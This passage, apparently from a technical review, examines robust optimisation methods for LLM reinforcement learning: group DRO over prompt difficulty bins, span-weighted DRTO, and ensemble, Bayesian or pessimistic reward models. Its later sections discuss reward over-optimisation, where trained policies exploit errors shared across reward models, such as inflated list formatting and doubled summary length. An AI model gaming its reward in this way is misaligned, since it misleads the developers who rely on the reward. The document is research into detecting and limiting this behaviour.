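| Model | Method | Pass@8 | Relative gain | Mean@8, average of six benchmarks | Mean@8, MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 50.74 | – | 25.8 | 50.62 |
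| 1.7B | Prompt-GDRO | 55.68 | 9.74% | 29.7 | 63.20 |
| 1.7B | Rollout-GDRO | 56.14 | 10.64% | 30.0 | 63.98 |
| 4B | GRPO | 56.31 | – | 38.0 | 72.05 |
| 4B | Prompt-GDRO | 63.70 | 13.13% | 43.6 | 75.78 |
| 4B | Rollout-GDRO | 62.27 | 10.59% | 43.5 | 75.20 |
| 8B | GRPO | 62.04 | – | 43.6 | 73.45 |
| 8B | Prompt-GDRO | 67.60 | 8.96% | 46.9 | 76.18 |
| 8B | Rollout-GDRO | 67.75 | 9.20% | 46.1 | 77.88 |

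The pass@8 gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points, and both methods beat GRPO on every benchmark at every size. But each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, and Panaganti and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. Some of the differences are small. At 4B, for example, Prompt-GDRO's gain on two years of AIME competition problems is one problem in 60.

It is also odd that two such different methods gain almost the same amount for the same model sizes and benchmarks. On MATH 500, the 1.7B model goes from 50.6 to 63.2 with the first method and 64.0 with the second. On Minerva, another mathematics set, the 4B model goes from 17.8 to 26.7 with the first and 26.5 with the second. Either an unlucky baseline run or a benefit that both methods share would produce this pattern. Repeating the GRPO runs with new seeds would show which explanation is right.

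### Robustness or curriculum

The only worst-group scores are outside the table, in a smaller study on the MATH benchmark. First-attempt accuracy in the worst group was 33.9 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 with a version of group DRO based on fixed classes, and 39.6 with Prompt-GDRO's smoothed scores. The paper doesn't report average accuracy alongside these figures, so Prompt-GDRO's 5.7-point gain over GRPO could come from a general improvement across groups. In the main runs, Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy on MATH 500 by 2.7 to 12.6 points.

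In the main experiments, the weights concentrated on bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 lies between 0.6 and 0.9. A prompt that the model solves with probability s on a single attempt has a pass@8 of 1 − (1 − s)⁸, so these prompts have single-attempt success rates of about 11 to 25 per cent. Bin 0 holds prompts with success rates below 1.3 per cent, and bin 9 holds everything above 25 per cent, from fairly hard problems to trivial ones. An adversary that scored bins by error rate alone would put the most weight on bin 0.

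Such an adversary would gain little from it, because four responses to a prompt in bin 0 include a correct one at most 5 per cent of the time, and without a correct one all the advantages are zero, whatever their weight. For prompts in bins 6 to 8, between 37 and 68 per cent of groups contain both right and wrong answers. The weights therefore went to difficult prompts from which the model could still learn, so the weighting was a curriculum rather than a worst case. The lay summary of the conference version, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning*, similarly describes the method as following the model's "reasoning frontier".

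Dividing by bin share could have produced this pattern without any measure of difficulty. Late in training, about 45 per cent of the 1.7B model's prompts were still in bin 0, so the division would shrink that bin's score and enlarge the scores of the sparse middle bins. Rollout-GDRO also took responses away from bin 0. One caption labels the prompts in that bin as solved, but by the paper's definition the model almost never solves them.

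A curriculum may well be useful, and the pass@8 gains are consistent with that. But it offers no particular protection if users start asking the kinds of question in bin 0. A simple control would be GRPO with no adversary and a fixed extra weight on prompts that the model solves 10 to 25 per cent of the time. If this control matched Prompt-GDRO both on average and on the worst topic, the adversarial game would be unnecessary.

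### What the no-regret guarantee covers

An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. When the policy and the adversary both have no regret, the averages of their choices approach a solution of the min-max problem. Panaganti and colleagues prove a version of this result for fixed groups and bounded, convex losses. With suitable step sizes, averaging the policy's parameters over T rounds brings the worst-group loss to within order 1/√T of the best possible.

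Soma and colleagues obtain an error of order √(m · ln m/T) for m groups sampled one at a time. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) shows that about m · ln m/ε² samples are enough for an error of ε, while any method needs at least about m/ε². The number of samples needed to protect fixed groups thus grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

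Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that neural policies are not convex and present their theorem as an idealised way to think about the method. The algorithm in the theorem also differs from the one used in the experiments. Its adversary multiplies running weights, whereas Prompt-GDRO exponentiates a moving average. It also evaluates averaged parameters rather than the best checkpoint, which the experiments use.

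A deeper problem is that the error rate inside a bin can hardly change, because success rates define the bins. If training raises a prompt's pass@8 from 0.05 to 0.65, the prompt moves from bin 0 to bin 6, and the prompts that remain in bin 0 still fail more than 90 per cent of the time by the same measure. The worst bin's error rate stays above 90 per cent until bin 0 is empty, even if the policy has learned to solve 99 per cent of the data. A guarantee about the worst bin would give almost no information about progress, even if the theorem applied.

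### Groups that stay fixed

Groups defined by task, topic or user do not have this problem. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), the offline forerunner, trains on recorded comparisons from several groups of people with different preferences. It minimises the worst group's preference loss by alternating between gradient steps on the policy and multiplicative steps on the group weights. A DPO-type loss directly measures how badly the policy fits a group, so it does not average out to zero as the loss in group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does. The 2024 method is also abbreviated GRPO, but the two are unrelated.

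Follow-up papers modify the weight update. *STaR-DRO* (2026), on supervised fine-tuning for structured outputs, argues that exponential weights can become highly variable and destabilise the gradients, and that raising one group's weight necessarily lowers the others'. It replaces the exponential update with a sparse rule that also tracks past losses. *TPO* (2026), an offline successor to DPO, keeps the exponential update but limits how far the group weights can move, and adds Wasserstein-style perturbations of the text embeddings within each group.

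Ramesh and colleagues ran the most direct test with PPO-style updates, using whole tasks as groups. Their ambiguity set contains every weighting of the tasks, with a total variation penalty for departing from equal weights. Without the penalty, nearly all the weight went to the current worst task and jumped to another task when that one became the worst. Countdown, an arithmetic game, received almost no weight after the first steps.

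They therefore replaced the penalty with a score that adds a task's latest improvement to its reward, with a coefficient setting how much the reward counts. Tasks with low scores gain weight. Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward supply no gradient, and they are more common in some tasks than in others, so a task with a weight of one third can supply much less than a third of the gradient. To correct this, their sampler draws extra prompts from tasks with many such prompts until the prompts that do supply a gradient match the task weights.

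On nine tasks (three difficulty levels each of Countdown, logic puzzles and abstract pattern problems), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached 46.3 per cent on its worst task. That was 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards prompts without a gradient and resamples. With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and pattern problems, worst-task accuracy was 12.6 points above DAPO's 25.0 per cent. Group DRO is meant to improve worst-task accuracy, though these gains are only for tasks in the training mix. On the nine tasks, raising the coefficient on the reward improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average.

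## Reweighting segments of a response

A wrong answer to a maths problem often contains several correct steps and one bad one, but a weight on the prompt or its group applies equally to every step. Distributionally Robust Token Optimization (DRTO), by Jin and colleagues, instead lets the adversary weight segments of responses. It solves the exact KL dual on every training batch, inside an otherwise ordinary PPO loop.

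### A reward for every token

DRTO builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), the method proposed in *DPO Meets PPO*, which gives every token a learned reward and not just the last one. For the standard objective with its KL penalty, the ideal policy π* satisfies, at each token,

β · ln(π*/π0) = r + V*(text including the token) − V*(text before it),

where r is the token's own reward and V* is the best value attainable from a given text. When these terms are summed over a response, every V* cancels except the prompt's. The log-ratios therefore add up to the response's total reward minus a constant for the prompt. A token that spoils a promising answer gets a negative reward immediately.

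Nobody has π*, so RTO trains a model π_dpo on recorded preferences with DPO and uses it as a substitute. The reward for a token becomes

β₁ · ln(π_dpo/π0) − β · ln(π/π0),

plus the reward model's score on the last token. The second term is the usual drift penalty. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, RTO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0 per cent, compared with 19.5 for PPO from the same starting model.

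Jin and colleagues set β₁ to 0.05. For their maths experiments, the DPO model was trained on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, so its token rewards may contain little information about which line of a calculation is wrong.

### From spans to a weighted update

One round of the KL version runs as follows:

1. Sample 512 responses, compute an advantage for every token with the critic, and train on 256 responses at a time.
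2. Cut each response at tokens to which the sampling policy gave a probability below 0.05. Every span must have at least 16 tokens, and a response can have at most eight spans.
3. Average the clipped PPO loss over the tokens of each span s to get L_s.
4. Give every response the same nominal probability and divide it among the response's spans. This is P.
5. Search for the temperature λ at which the worst-case weights, q_s proportional to P_s · exp(L_s/λ), have a KL divergence of 0.01 from P.
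6. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_s · L_s, treating the weights as constants.

The last step applies the envelope theorem. Jin and colleagues also compute the weights over all spans in the batch of 256 responses, rather than separately for each processor's share, so the adversary can reweight up to 2,048 spans together.

Training took 1.17 times as long with the adversary as without it. Searching for λ over 2,048 numbers takes almost no time, so the extra time probably comes from computing every span's loss before the first gradient step.

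### Three spans

Suppose a batch contains one response with three equally long spans. The first sets up the problem well, the second does routine algebra, and the third contains an arithmetic slip. Before the first policy update on this batch, every probability ratio is 1, so a span's loss is minus its mean advantage. With a KL radius of 0.01, the search gives λ ≈ 3.25.

| Span | Mean advantage | Loss | Worst-case weight | Multiplier | Advantage after weighting |
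|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.283 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Algebra | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.320 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Slip | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.397 | 1.19 | −0.71 |

The average loss rises from 0 to 0.065. The update still encourages the good set-up, but less strongly, and discourages the slip more strongly. An adversary that weighted whole responses would have a loss of 0 here and could not put extra weight on the slip alone.

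The chi-squared version needs no search because its bound depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the span losses. At its radius of 0.1, the multipliers in this example would be 0.65, 0.93 and 1.42.

The adversary is weak at a KL radius of 0.01. The small-radius formula gives a λ of about seven times the standard deviation of the losses, so a span whose loss is one standard deviation above average gets only about 15 per cent more weight than an average span.

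### Is a high-loss span a difficult one?

An advantage measures the outcome relative to the critic's prediction, which is not the same as difficulty, although Jin and colleagues present the weights as emphasising difficult response segments. With pass-or-fail rewards and an accurate critic, a problem that the policy never solves has predicted and actual rewards of 0, so the advantages are all zero. If the policy solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, the advantages in a failed response add up to −0.9. The adversary therefore gives more weight to unexpected failures on easy problems than to routine failures on hard ones.

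Errors in the critic can also cause a high loss. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that PPO's critics ranked alternative steps in maths solutions barely better than chance. If the critic overrates the text before a span, that span will seem to do worse than expected. An adversary that looks for the highest losses will select such spans along with those that contain real mistakes.

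Even with an accurate critic, the higher loss can fall in the wrong span. Jin and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which spreads each change in predicted value over the preceding tokens, with a decay of 0.95 per token. Suppose a new span begins with a token that lowers the value by 1, and nothing changes afterwards. That token has a loss of 1, the token before it 0.95, the one before that 0.90, and so on. A preceding span of 16 tokens then has a mean loss of 0.66, while the span that starts with the mistake has a mean loss of at most 0.06. If the cuts come just before the tokens that matter, the adversary gives more weight to the span before each mistake than to the span that contains it.

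Some evidence supports cutting at low-probability tokens. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) used the same idea with a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Its cuts gave better accuracy than fixed-length segments or line breaks, even with a smaller sampling budget. But it measured each segment's advantage by sampling nine continuations from each end and comparing the success rates, so its results do not depend on a critic. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) describes two common kinds of low-probability token. Some, such as "confuse", express real doubt, while others, such as "Okay" and "Just", are largely interchangeable with other words. A cut at an interchangeable word marks a choice of phrasing and is a weak sign of difficulty.

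GRPO could not simply replace PPO here because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Before the policy changes, all spans of a response therefore have the same loss, and the adversary cannot increase the loss by reweighting them.

### What extra weight on failures does by itself

Weighting failures more heavily changes training even when robustness is not the aim. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) scaled the advantages of correct and incorrect answers separately on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. More weight on incorrect answers kept the outputs more varied and made them longer, but slowed the rise in training reward. Validation accuracy was best when correct answers had half the weight of incorrect ones. DRTO with a radius of 0.01 gives a span one standard deviation better than average about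 three-quarters of the weight of a span one standard deviation worse than average. This weighting might therefore give DRTO some gain in accuracy, whether or not the prompts shift.

The benefit depends on the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that penalising wrong answers alone often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Tang and colleagues found that penalising only wrong answers did no better than training on both kinds of answer for their maths model, and that it damaged the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model. *ResRL* (2026) suggests that such damage occurs because right and wrong answers share many valid tokens, which the extra penalty also suppresses. Span weights could reduce this problem by separating the sound parts of a wrong answer from the rest, if the advantages locate the mistake correctly.

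### Shifts in spans and shifts in prompts

DRTO is intended to keep answers reliable when the wording, format or language of a prompt changes. But its KL ball, like any other, can only reweight existing data, which here are spans that the policy wrote in response to training prompts. In *Distributionally Robust Learning*, Chen and Paschalidis (2020) warn that this restriction could hurt generalisation. Paschalidis also co-wrote the DRTO paper.

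The ball does include some changes in the mix of training prompts. Let Q_i be the total weight on response i and P_i its nominal probability. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the adversary's budget into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q_i · ln(Q_i/P_i) + Σ Q_i · KL(Q(span | i) ‖ P(span | i)).

The first part measures how much the reweighting favours some responses over others, and the second measures how much it favours some spans within a response. A change in users could shift the weights between responses, but it could not shift only the weights within a response. The policy writes its spans in order, so no change in the prompts can make the third span of a given response more common without also making the first two more common.

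The choice of loss further weakens the link to prompts, much as it does in Prompt-GDRO. If the critic is exact and the policy has not changed since sampling, the expected PPO loss is zero on every prompt, so changing the prompt mix cannot raise it. The adversary finds high losses in a batch only because some sampled responses were worse than others or because the critic was wrong. A worst case over prompts would have to use the policy's value on each prompt, as in the four-prompt example.

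### Results in maths and code

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on maths and Qwen3-8B on code, with one seed per run. The table compares the KL version, at a radius of 0.01, with RTO, which uses the same token rewards but no adversary.

| Benchmark | Task | RTO | KL version of DRTO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 73.2 | 77.3 | +4.1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 18.0 | 18.8 | +0.8 |
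| HumanEval | Short programs | 87.8 | 85.4 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 37.8 | 40.5 | +2.7 |

The gain on GSM8K is about 54 of 1,319 problems, more than the choice of test questions would easily explain. But with one seed, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from variation between training runs. The scores on MATH-500 and HumanEval changed by four problems each, in opposite directions. The larger MATH-500 gain in the abstract, 4.4 points, comes from the chi-squared version.

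DRPPO, the ablation most relevant to PPO itself, applies the same weights to plain PPO without the DPO-based token rewards. KL weights improved the score on only one of three benchmarks, GSM8K, where it rose from 73.2 to 77.0 per cent, nearly as high as with the token rewards. MATH-500 fell from 17.0 to 15.8, and GPQA stayed at 25.8, about what guessing among its four options would give.

### Whole responses and very small radii

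An earlier version of the paper weighted whole responses instead of spans. The KL variant of that method scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K, against the same 73.2 for RTO. This is slightly higher than the 77.3 with spans, so using spans brought no visible benefit on this benchmark. On plain PPO, whole-response KL weights raised the GSM8K score only from 73.2 to 73.8.

The whole-response experiments also included altered prompts. The KL version gained 5.3 points on the original GSM8K problems, 5.2 on German translations of them, and 3.2 on GSM-Plus, which adds distractors and changes numbers. If the adversary protected mainly against shifts, the gains should have been larger on the altered problems.

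Jin and colleagues also trained on GSM8K's training problems and tested on its test set. The KL version scored 80.1 per cent, RTO 80.2 and PPO 78.1. Compared with RTO, robust training neither helped nor noticeably hurt accuracy when training and test problems came from the same source.

The test of different radii raises the most doubt about the adversary's role. With whole-response weights, GSM8K accuracy was 78.4 per cent at a KL radius of 0.001 and 78.3 per cent at 0.5. At the smaller radius, the weights typically differ from uniform by only about 4 per cent. The adversary disappears as the radius approaches zero, so accuracy should approach RTO's 73.2 per cent if the two methods differ in no other way. The gain over RTO is about five points at both radii, which suggests that much of it comes from something other than the adversary.

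In the span experiments, DRTO started with a policy KL coefficient of 0.005 and sampled 512 responses per round, whereas RTO started at 0.01 and sampled 256. Giving every response the same total weight, whatever its length, can also change the loss before any worst-case reweighting. Running DRTO over several seeds with its own settings but a radius of zero would show how much the worst-case weights contribute.

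## Protecting against an uncertain reward model

Reweighting prompts or spans helps only if the rewards are roughly right. If the reward model overrates long answers, a policy trained for the worst mix of prompts will still learn to write long answers. The adversary can instead alter the rewards. Hahami and colleagues replace the single score r(x, y) with a distribution p(r | x, y). This distribution may come from an ensemble of reward models or from a Bayesian head, which is a final layer whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values.

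### One effective reward per response

For each response, the adversary picks a distribution Q over rewards and pays λ for every nat of divergence from p:

r̃(x, y) = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + λ · KL(Q‖p) } = −λ · ln E_p[exp(−r/λ)].

The second equality applies the Gibbs step from the KL dual to possible rewards instead of prompts, and the result r̃ is the effective reward. The adversary chooses Q(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/λ), which is p tilted towards low rewards. For an ensemble of K equally trusted members, E_p is the average over their K scores.

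The trainer scores each finished response with every ensemble member, computes r̃ and assigns it to the last token in place of r. The rest of PPO, including the drift penalty, critic and clipping, stays the same, and GRPO can standardise r̃ within a group like any other reward. The ordinary policy gradient remains correct because r̃ is a fixed function of the prompt and response. The logarithm in r̃ covers only the uncertainty about one response's reward, not the policy's randomness, so this method avoids the gradient error from reweighting sampled responses.

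### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues recover all three from the effective reward r̃. A very large λ gives the mean, and a λ near zero gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2λ), which is the third method.

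If we fix a radius ρ for each response instead of a coefficient on the KL divergence, the penalty for a normal reward distribution is √(2ρ) · σ, as in the small-radius formula. Subtracting one standard deviation, another common rule, therefore corresponds to a KL ball of radius 0.5 around each response's reward distribution.

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0, perhaps because they penalise it for citing an invented source. The mean score is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

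| λ | Adversary's weight on the two low members | Effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

If all ten members score a plainer response to the same prompt 0.6, its effective reward is 0.6 at every temperature. PPO favours the suspect response when it optimises the mean, but favours the plainer one when it optimises the effective reward with λ below about 0.53.

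The Gaussian formula gives a value below zero, the lowest score any member gave, when λ is less than 0.1. No reweighting of the ten scores can produce a negative value. If the scores are a sample from a wider range of plausible rewards, a value below the lowest score is possible, but the formula then relies on a normal tail that nobody has observed.

### Why λ need not equal β

Hahami and colleagues set λ equal to β, which gives a variance penalty of σ²/(2β) and leaves no separate λ to tune. They also allow λ = cβ for any positive c. When λ = β, the ideal policy multiplies π0 by the harmonic mean of the members' factors exp(r_i/β). Mean aggregation uses their geometric mean, which one low score pulls down much less.

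The link between λ and β comes from a different derivation in the same paper. Treating the policy as a Bayesian posterior and averaging over reward uncertainty gives +β · ln E_p[exp(r/β)], where β must appear because it defines the likelihood. This formula is optimistic because it raises the reward of uncertain responses. The adversarial derivation doesn't link the two coefficients. There, β reflects how much the developer wants to preserve the reference model's behaviour, and λ reflects how much the developer trusts the reward. Tying them means that raising β to restrain the policy also weakens the adversary.

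In the settings that worked in practice, λ was far from equal to β. Coste and colleagues paired a β of 0.01 with a variance coefficient of 0.1 in some PPO runs. In the Gaussian formula, that coefficient corresponds to λ = 5, which is 500 times β. Setting λ equal to β would have given a coefficient of 50. Rescaling the rewards cannot explain the gap, because both λ and β are in units of reward. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned coefficient may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

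### What five members can estimate

Most ensembles have about five members. Inserting their scores directly into the effective reward gives an estimate that is too high on average, because the logarithm is concave. The Gaussian formula avoids this bias when rewards are normally distributed, but it requires the variance, and a variance estimated from five scores has a relative standard error of √(2/4), or 71 per cent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles.

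How much this matters depends on λ. At λ = σ, the true penalty is 0.5σ and the standard error of its estimate is 0.35σ, less than the 0.45σ error in the mean of five scores. At λ = σ/4, the true penalty is 2σ and the standard error is 1.4σ. For normal rewards, the lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16σ below the mean. The direct estimate cannot go below that score, so on average it misses at least 0.84σ of the 2σ penalty.

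The same five models score every response, so these errors do not average out during training, and PPO raises the probability of whatever the models jointly overrate. If one reward model in five penalises a certain flaw, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of five independently drawn models will penalise it.

The arbitrary reward offsets cause another error, because they differ between members. If one member's offset on a prompt is −5, that member probably gives every response its lowest score, so the minimum is just that member's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because an offset shifts it equally for every response to the prompt.

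### One adversary over whole reward models

In the version above, the adversary may believe one member about one response and a different member about the next. The alternative is a single set of weights q over the K members that applies to every response. Let J_i(π) be the policy's average reward according to member i, and P the uniform distribution over members. Leaving out the drift penalty, which is the same for every member, the worst case is

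min over q of Σ q_i · J_i(π), subject to KL(q‖P) ≤ ρ.

This has the same form as the worst case over prompts, with reward models in place of prompts and J_i in place of V(x). The worst-case weights are therefore q_i ∝ exp(−J_i/λ), and the dual is

worst-case value = sup over λ > 0 of { −λ · ln[(1/K) · Σ exp(−J_i(π)/λ)] − λρ }.

The averages are now inside the exponential, so one KL ball couples all prompts and responses. By the envelope theorem, the gradient is that of ordinary PPO with reward Σ q_i · r_i(x, y). A trainer would score the batch with every ensemble member, average each member's scores and compute q once from those averages. Until the next batch, each response's reward would be the q-weighted mean of its scores.

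At the same λ, this adversary is never more pessimistic than separate ones, because it must make one choice for everything. For example, suppose one reward model scores three responses 1, 0 and 0.3, and another scores them 0, 1 and 0.3. With a very small λ, separate adversaries give effective rewards of 0, 0 and 0.3, so the policy chooses the third response. A single adversary must pick one model, and a policy that splits evenly between the first two responses gets an expected reward of 0.5 under either.

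The single adversary also reacts late. In the earlier example, eight members score the suspect response 1 and two score it 0. If all other responses score 0.6, the ten members' averages are almost equal while the suspect response is rare. Their weights are then almost equal too, so the suspect response gets a reward of about 0.8. The weights shift only as the policy uses it more. At λ = 0.25 and with no drift penalty, training stops increasing its use when it makes up about 25 per cent of the output. Separate adversaries at the same λ give it a reward of 0.38, which is below 0.6, so training discourages it from the start.

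Suppose the reward model has a Bayesian linear head, so the reward is w · φ(x, y), where φ is the response's feature vector and w is normally distributed with covariance S. Separate adversaries subtract the average of φᵀSφ/(2λ), while a single adversary subtracts φ̄ᵀSφ̄/(2λ), where φ̄ is the average feature vector. The first penalty is larger by tr(S · Cov(φ))/(2λ), so separate adversaries add a penalty for variety among responses.

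Published methods that perturb a whole reward model have used other uncertainty sets. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers every linear head within a given Euclidean distance of the fitted one. A response's advantage A_j is linear in the head, so the smallest change to the head that reverses the advantage's sign has size |A_j|/‖h_j − h̄‖, where h_j is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the baseline. If this distance is small, the advantage should not be trusted. The Bayesian counterpart uses an ellipsoid that reflects the preference data instead of a ball, and the probability of a sign flip instead of the worst case.

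### Ensembles in PPO

Coste and colleagues tested the older rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. They fine-tuned five proxy models of 44 million parameters from the same base with different random seeds, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the preference labels. Without a drift penalty, both the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required β = 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

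With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean reward, but only about 20 per cent when PPO also penalised the variance. Optimising the mean alone had moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty limited this.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. In PPO, ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs gave more reward for a given drift than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Over-optimisation still occurred, most often with single models and least often with the pretraining ensembles. Taking the minimum generally worked worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean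 minus one standard deviation, which is evidence against using a very small λ.

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, but sharing most of the network among its members reduces this. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), PPO reached a similar gold reward with three linear heads on one reward model and with three separate reward models.

None of these experiments used the exact effective reward at an intermediate λ, and Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. The PPO evidence therefore covers only the formula's two limiting cases and approximations to the formula.

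### Pessimistic reward models and Bayesian heads

Pessimism can also be built into the reward model before PPO starts. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PET. At each step, PET selects the response that the current reward model scores highest among 64 samples. A gradient step then lowers the scores of responses selected this way relative to those from a reference policy, while a second loss term keeps the model consistent with the recorded preferences. The adversary therefore chooses a whole reward model, constrained by its fit to the data rather than by a KL ball. PPO then runs as usual with the reward model frozen.

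The PET experiments used one-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with drift penalty | PPO without drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 per cent (9.2) | 7.2 per cent (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 per cent (11.6) | 40.8 per cent (114.0) |

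The pessimistic reward prevented the collapse that PPO suffered without a drift penalty. Without the penalty, it scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward with the penalty, and this difference was reported without error estimates. Using both protections together was worse than using either alone. On a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, PET without a drift penalty scored 98.3, against 91.8 for ordinary PPO with the penalty. The same classifier labelled the preferences and judged the results on this task.

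Bayesian heads have had less testing. The Laplace approximation, a common construction, fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. It suits the formula μ − σ²/(2λ) well because the reward distribution is then normal and one pass through the network gives both μ and σ². *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such heads with several kinds of ensemble on accuracy and calibration, but not in PPO. Model size and initialisation mattered more than the choice of method, and the paper recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. That advice may conflict with Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since ensemble members that start from the same reward model probably share more errors.

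Calibration matters because the penalty depends on σ². If the reported σ is half the true one, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Tuning λ can correct an error that is the same for all responses, but not one that makes the wrong responses look certain. Hahami and colleagues attribute poor calibration partly to hard preference labels, which record a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference identically. They suggest training on soft labels with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

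Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, calibrate reward intervals on held-out data and multiply each GRPO advantage by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the interval widens. They leave the rewards themselves unchanged. In their example, a verbose answer scores 20 and a good one 8 in a group of four whose mean is 9. The method almost removes the verbose answer's advantage, but GRPO still discourages the good answer because its score is below the unweighted mean. Lowering the verbose answer's reward to 4 before averaging would reduce the mean to 5 and give the good answer a positive advantage.

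Pan and colleagues tested their method on reward prediction but not on trained policies. On the half of the test responses where each method's estimated uncertainty was lowest, theirs explained 54.3 per cent of the variance in helpfulness ratings, against 52.7 for the best alternative. The calibration data also come from the reward model's training distribution, and the policy's responses move outside that distribution as the policy improves.

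### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to this approach is that it doesn't correct errors shared by all members of the ensemble. If every member overrates a response by b, then exp(−b/λ) factors out of the average and the effective reward rises by b, whatever λ is. Taking the minimum over the members also raises the reward by b.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of answers were formatted as lists. After PPO on an ensemble built from different pretraining runs, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble gave higher rewards to lists and long summaries, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for several language models that judge maths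 solutions together. Late in training, their combined reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell.

Adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a policy trained optimally on the mean of n reward models approaches the performance of one trained on the mean of all the models that the same process could produce, with the gap shrinking as 1/√n. Any bias in that overall mean remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the effect of correlated errors as an effective ensemble size, K/(1 + (K − 1)c), where K is the number of members and c is the average correlation between their errors. At c = 0.5, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the effective size stays below two however many are added.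 *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of combined models.

Correlation between members' errors also makes the adversary too weak. If the errors have equal variances, pairwise correlation c and no differences in offset, the expected sample variance between members is only 1 − c times the true error variance, so at c = 0.9 a variance penalty is on average a tenth of what it should be.

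Better statistics on the members' scores cannot recover the missing part either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function h(x, y) to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore arise because long answers are good or because all members overrate them.

Pretraining the ensemble members separately to make them more different did help, but it is expensive, and the list and length effects still appeared. Afrin and Shihab propose outside measurements of quality instead. A single imperfect judge is not enough, because its noise can't be distinguished from an error shared by all members. Two judges with independent errors, such as an exact checker and an unrelated model, make it possible to measure the shared variance. Their analysis concerns picking the best of several samples. Using the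 result in PPO also requires identifying which responses carry the shared error, for instance by measuring it separately for long and short answers, because adding the same extra variance to every response lowers all effective rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

Another option is to use an uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the preference data, even where all ensemble members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend this direction. A Bayesian linear head partly achieves this because its variance is large for unusual feature vectors, but it fails if the network maps a flawed answer to familiar features. PET goes further than a fixed ensemble because its adversary can lower any score that the preferences do not determine. But if annotators consistently preferred longer answers, a reward model that fits their choices will also score longer answers higher.

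## Penalties on the policy as protection against wrong rewards

An ensemble cannot detect errors that all its members share. The penalty for drifting from π0 does not require an estimate of the reward's uncertainty, and ordinary PPO already applies it. Convex duality shows that optimising with this penalty solves a worst-case problem in which an adversary edits the reward. The duality also shows which errors the penalty protects against.

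### The KL penalty as an adversary

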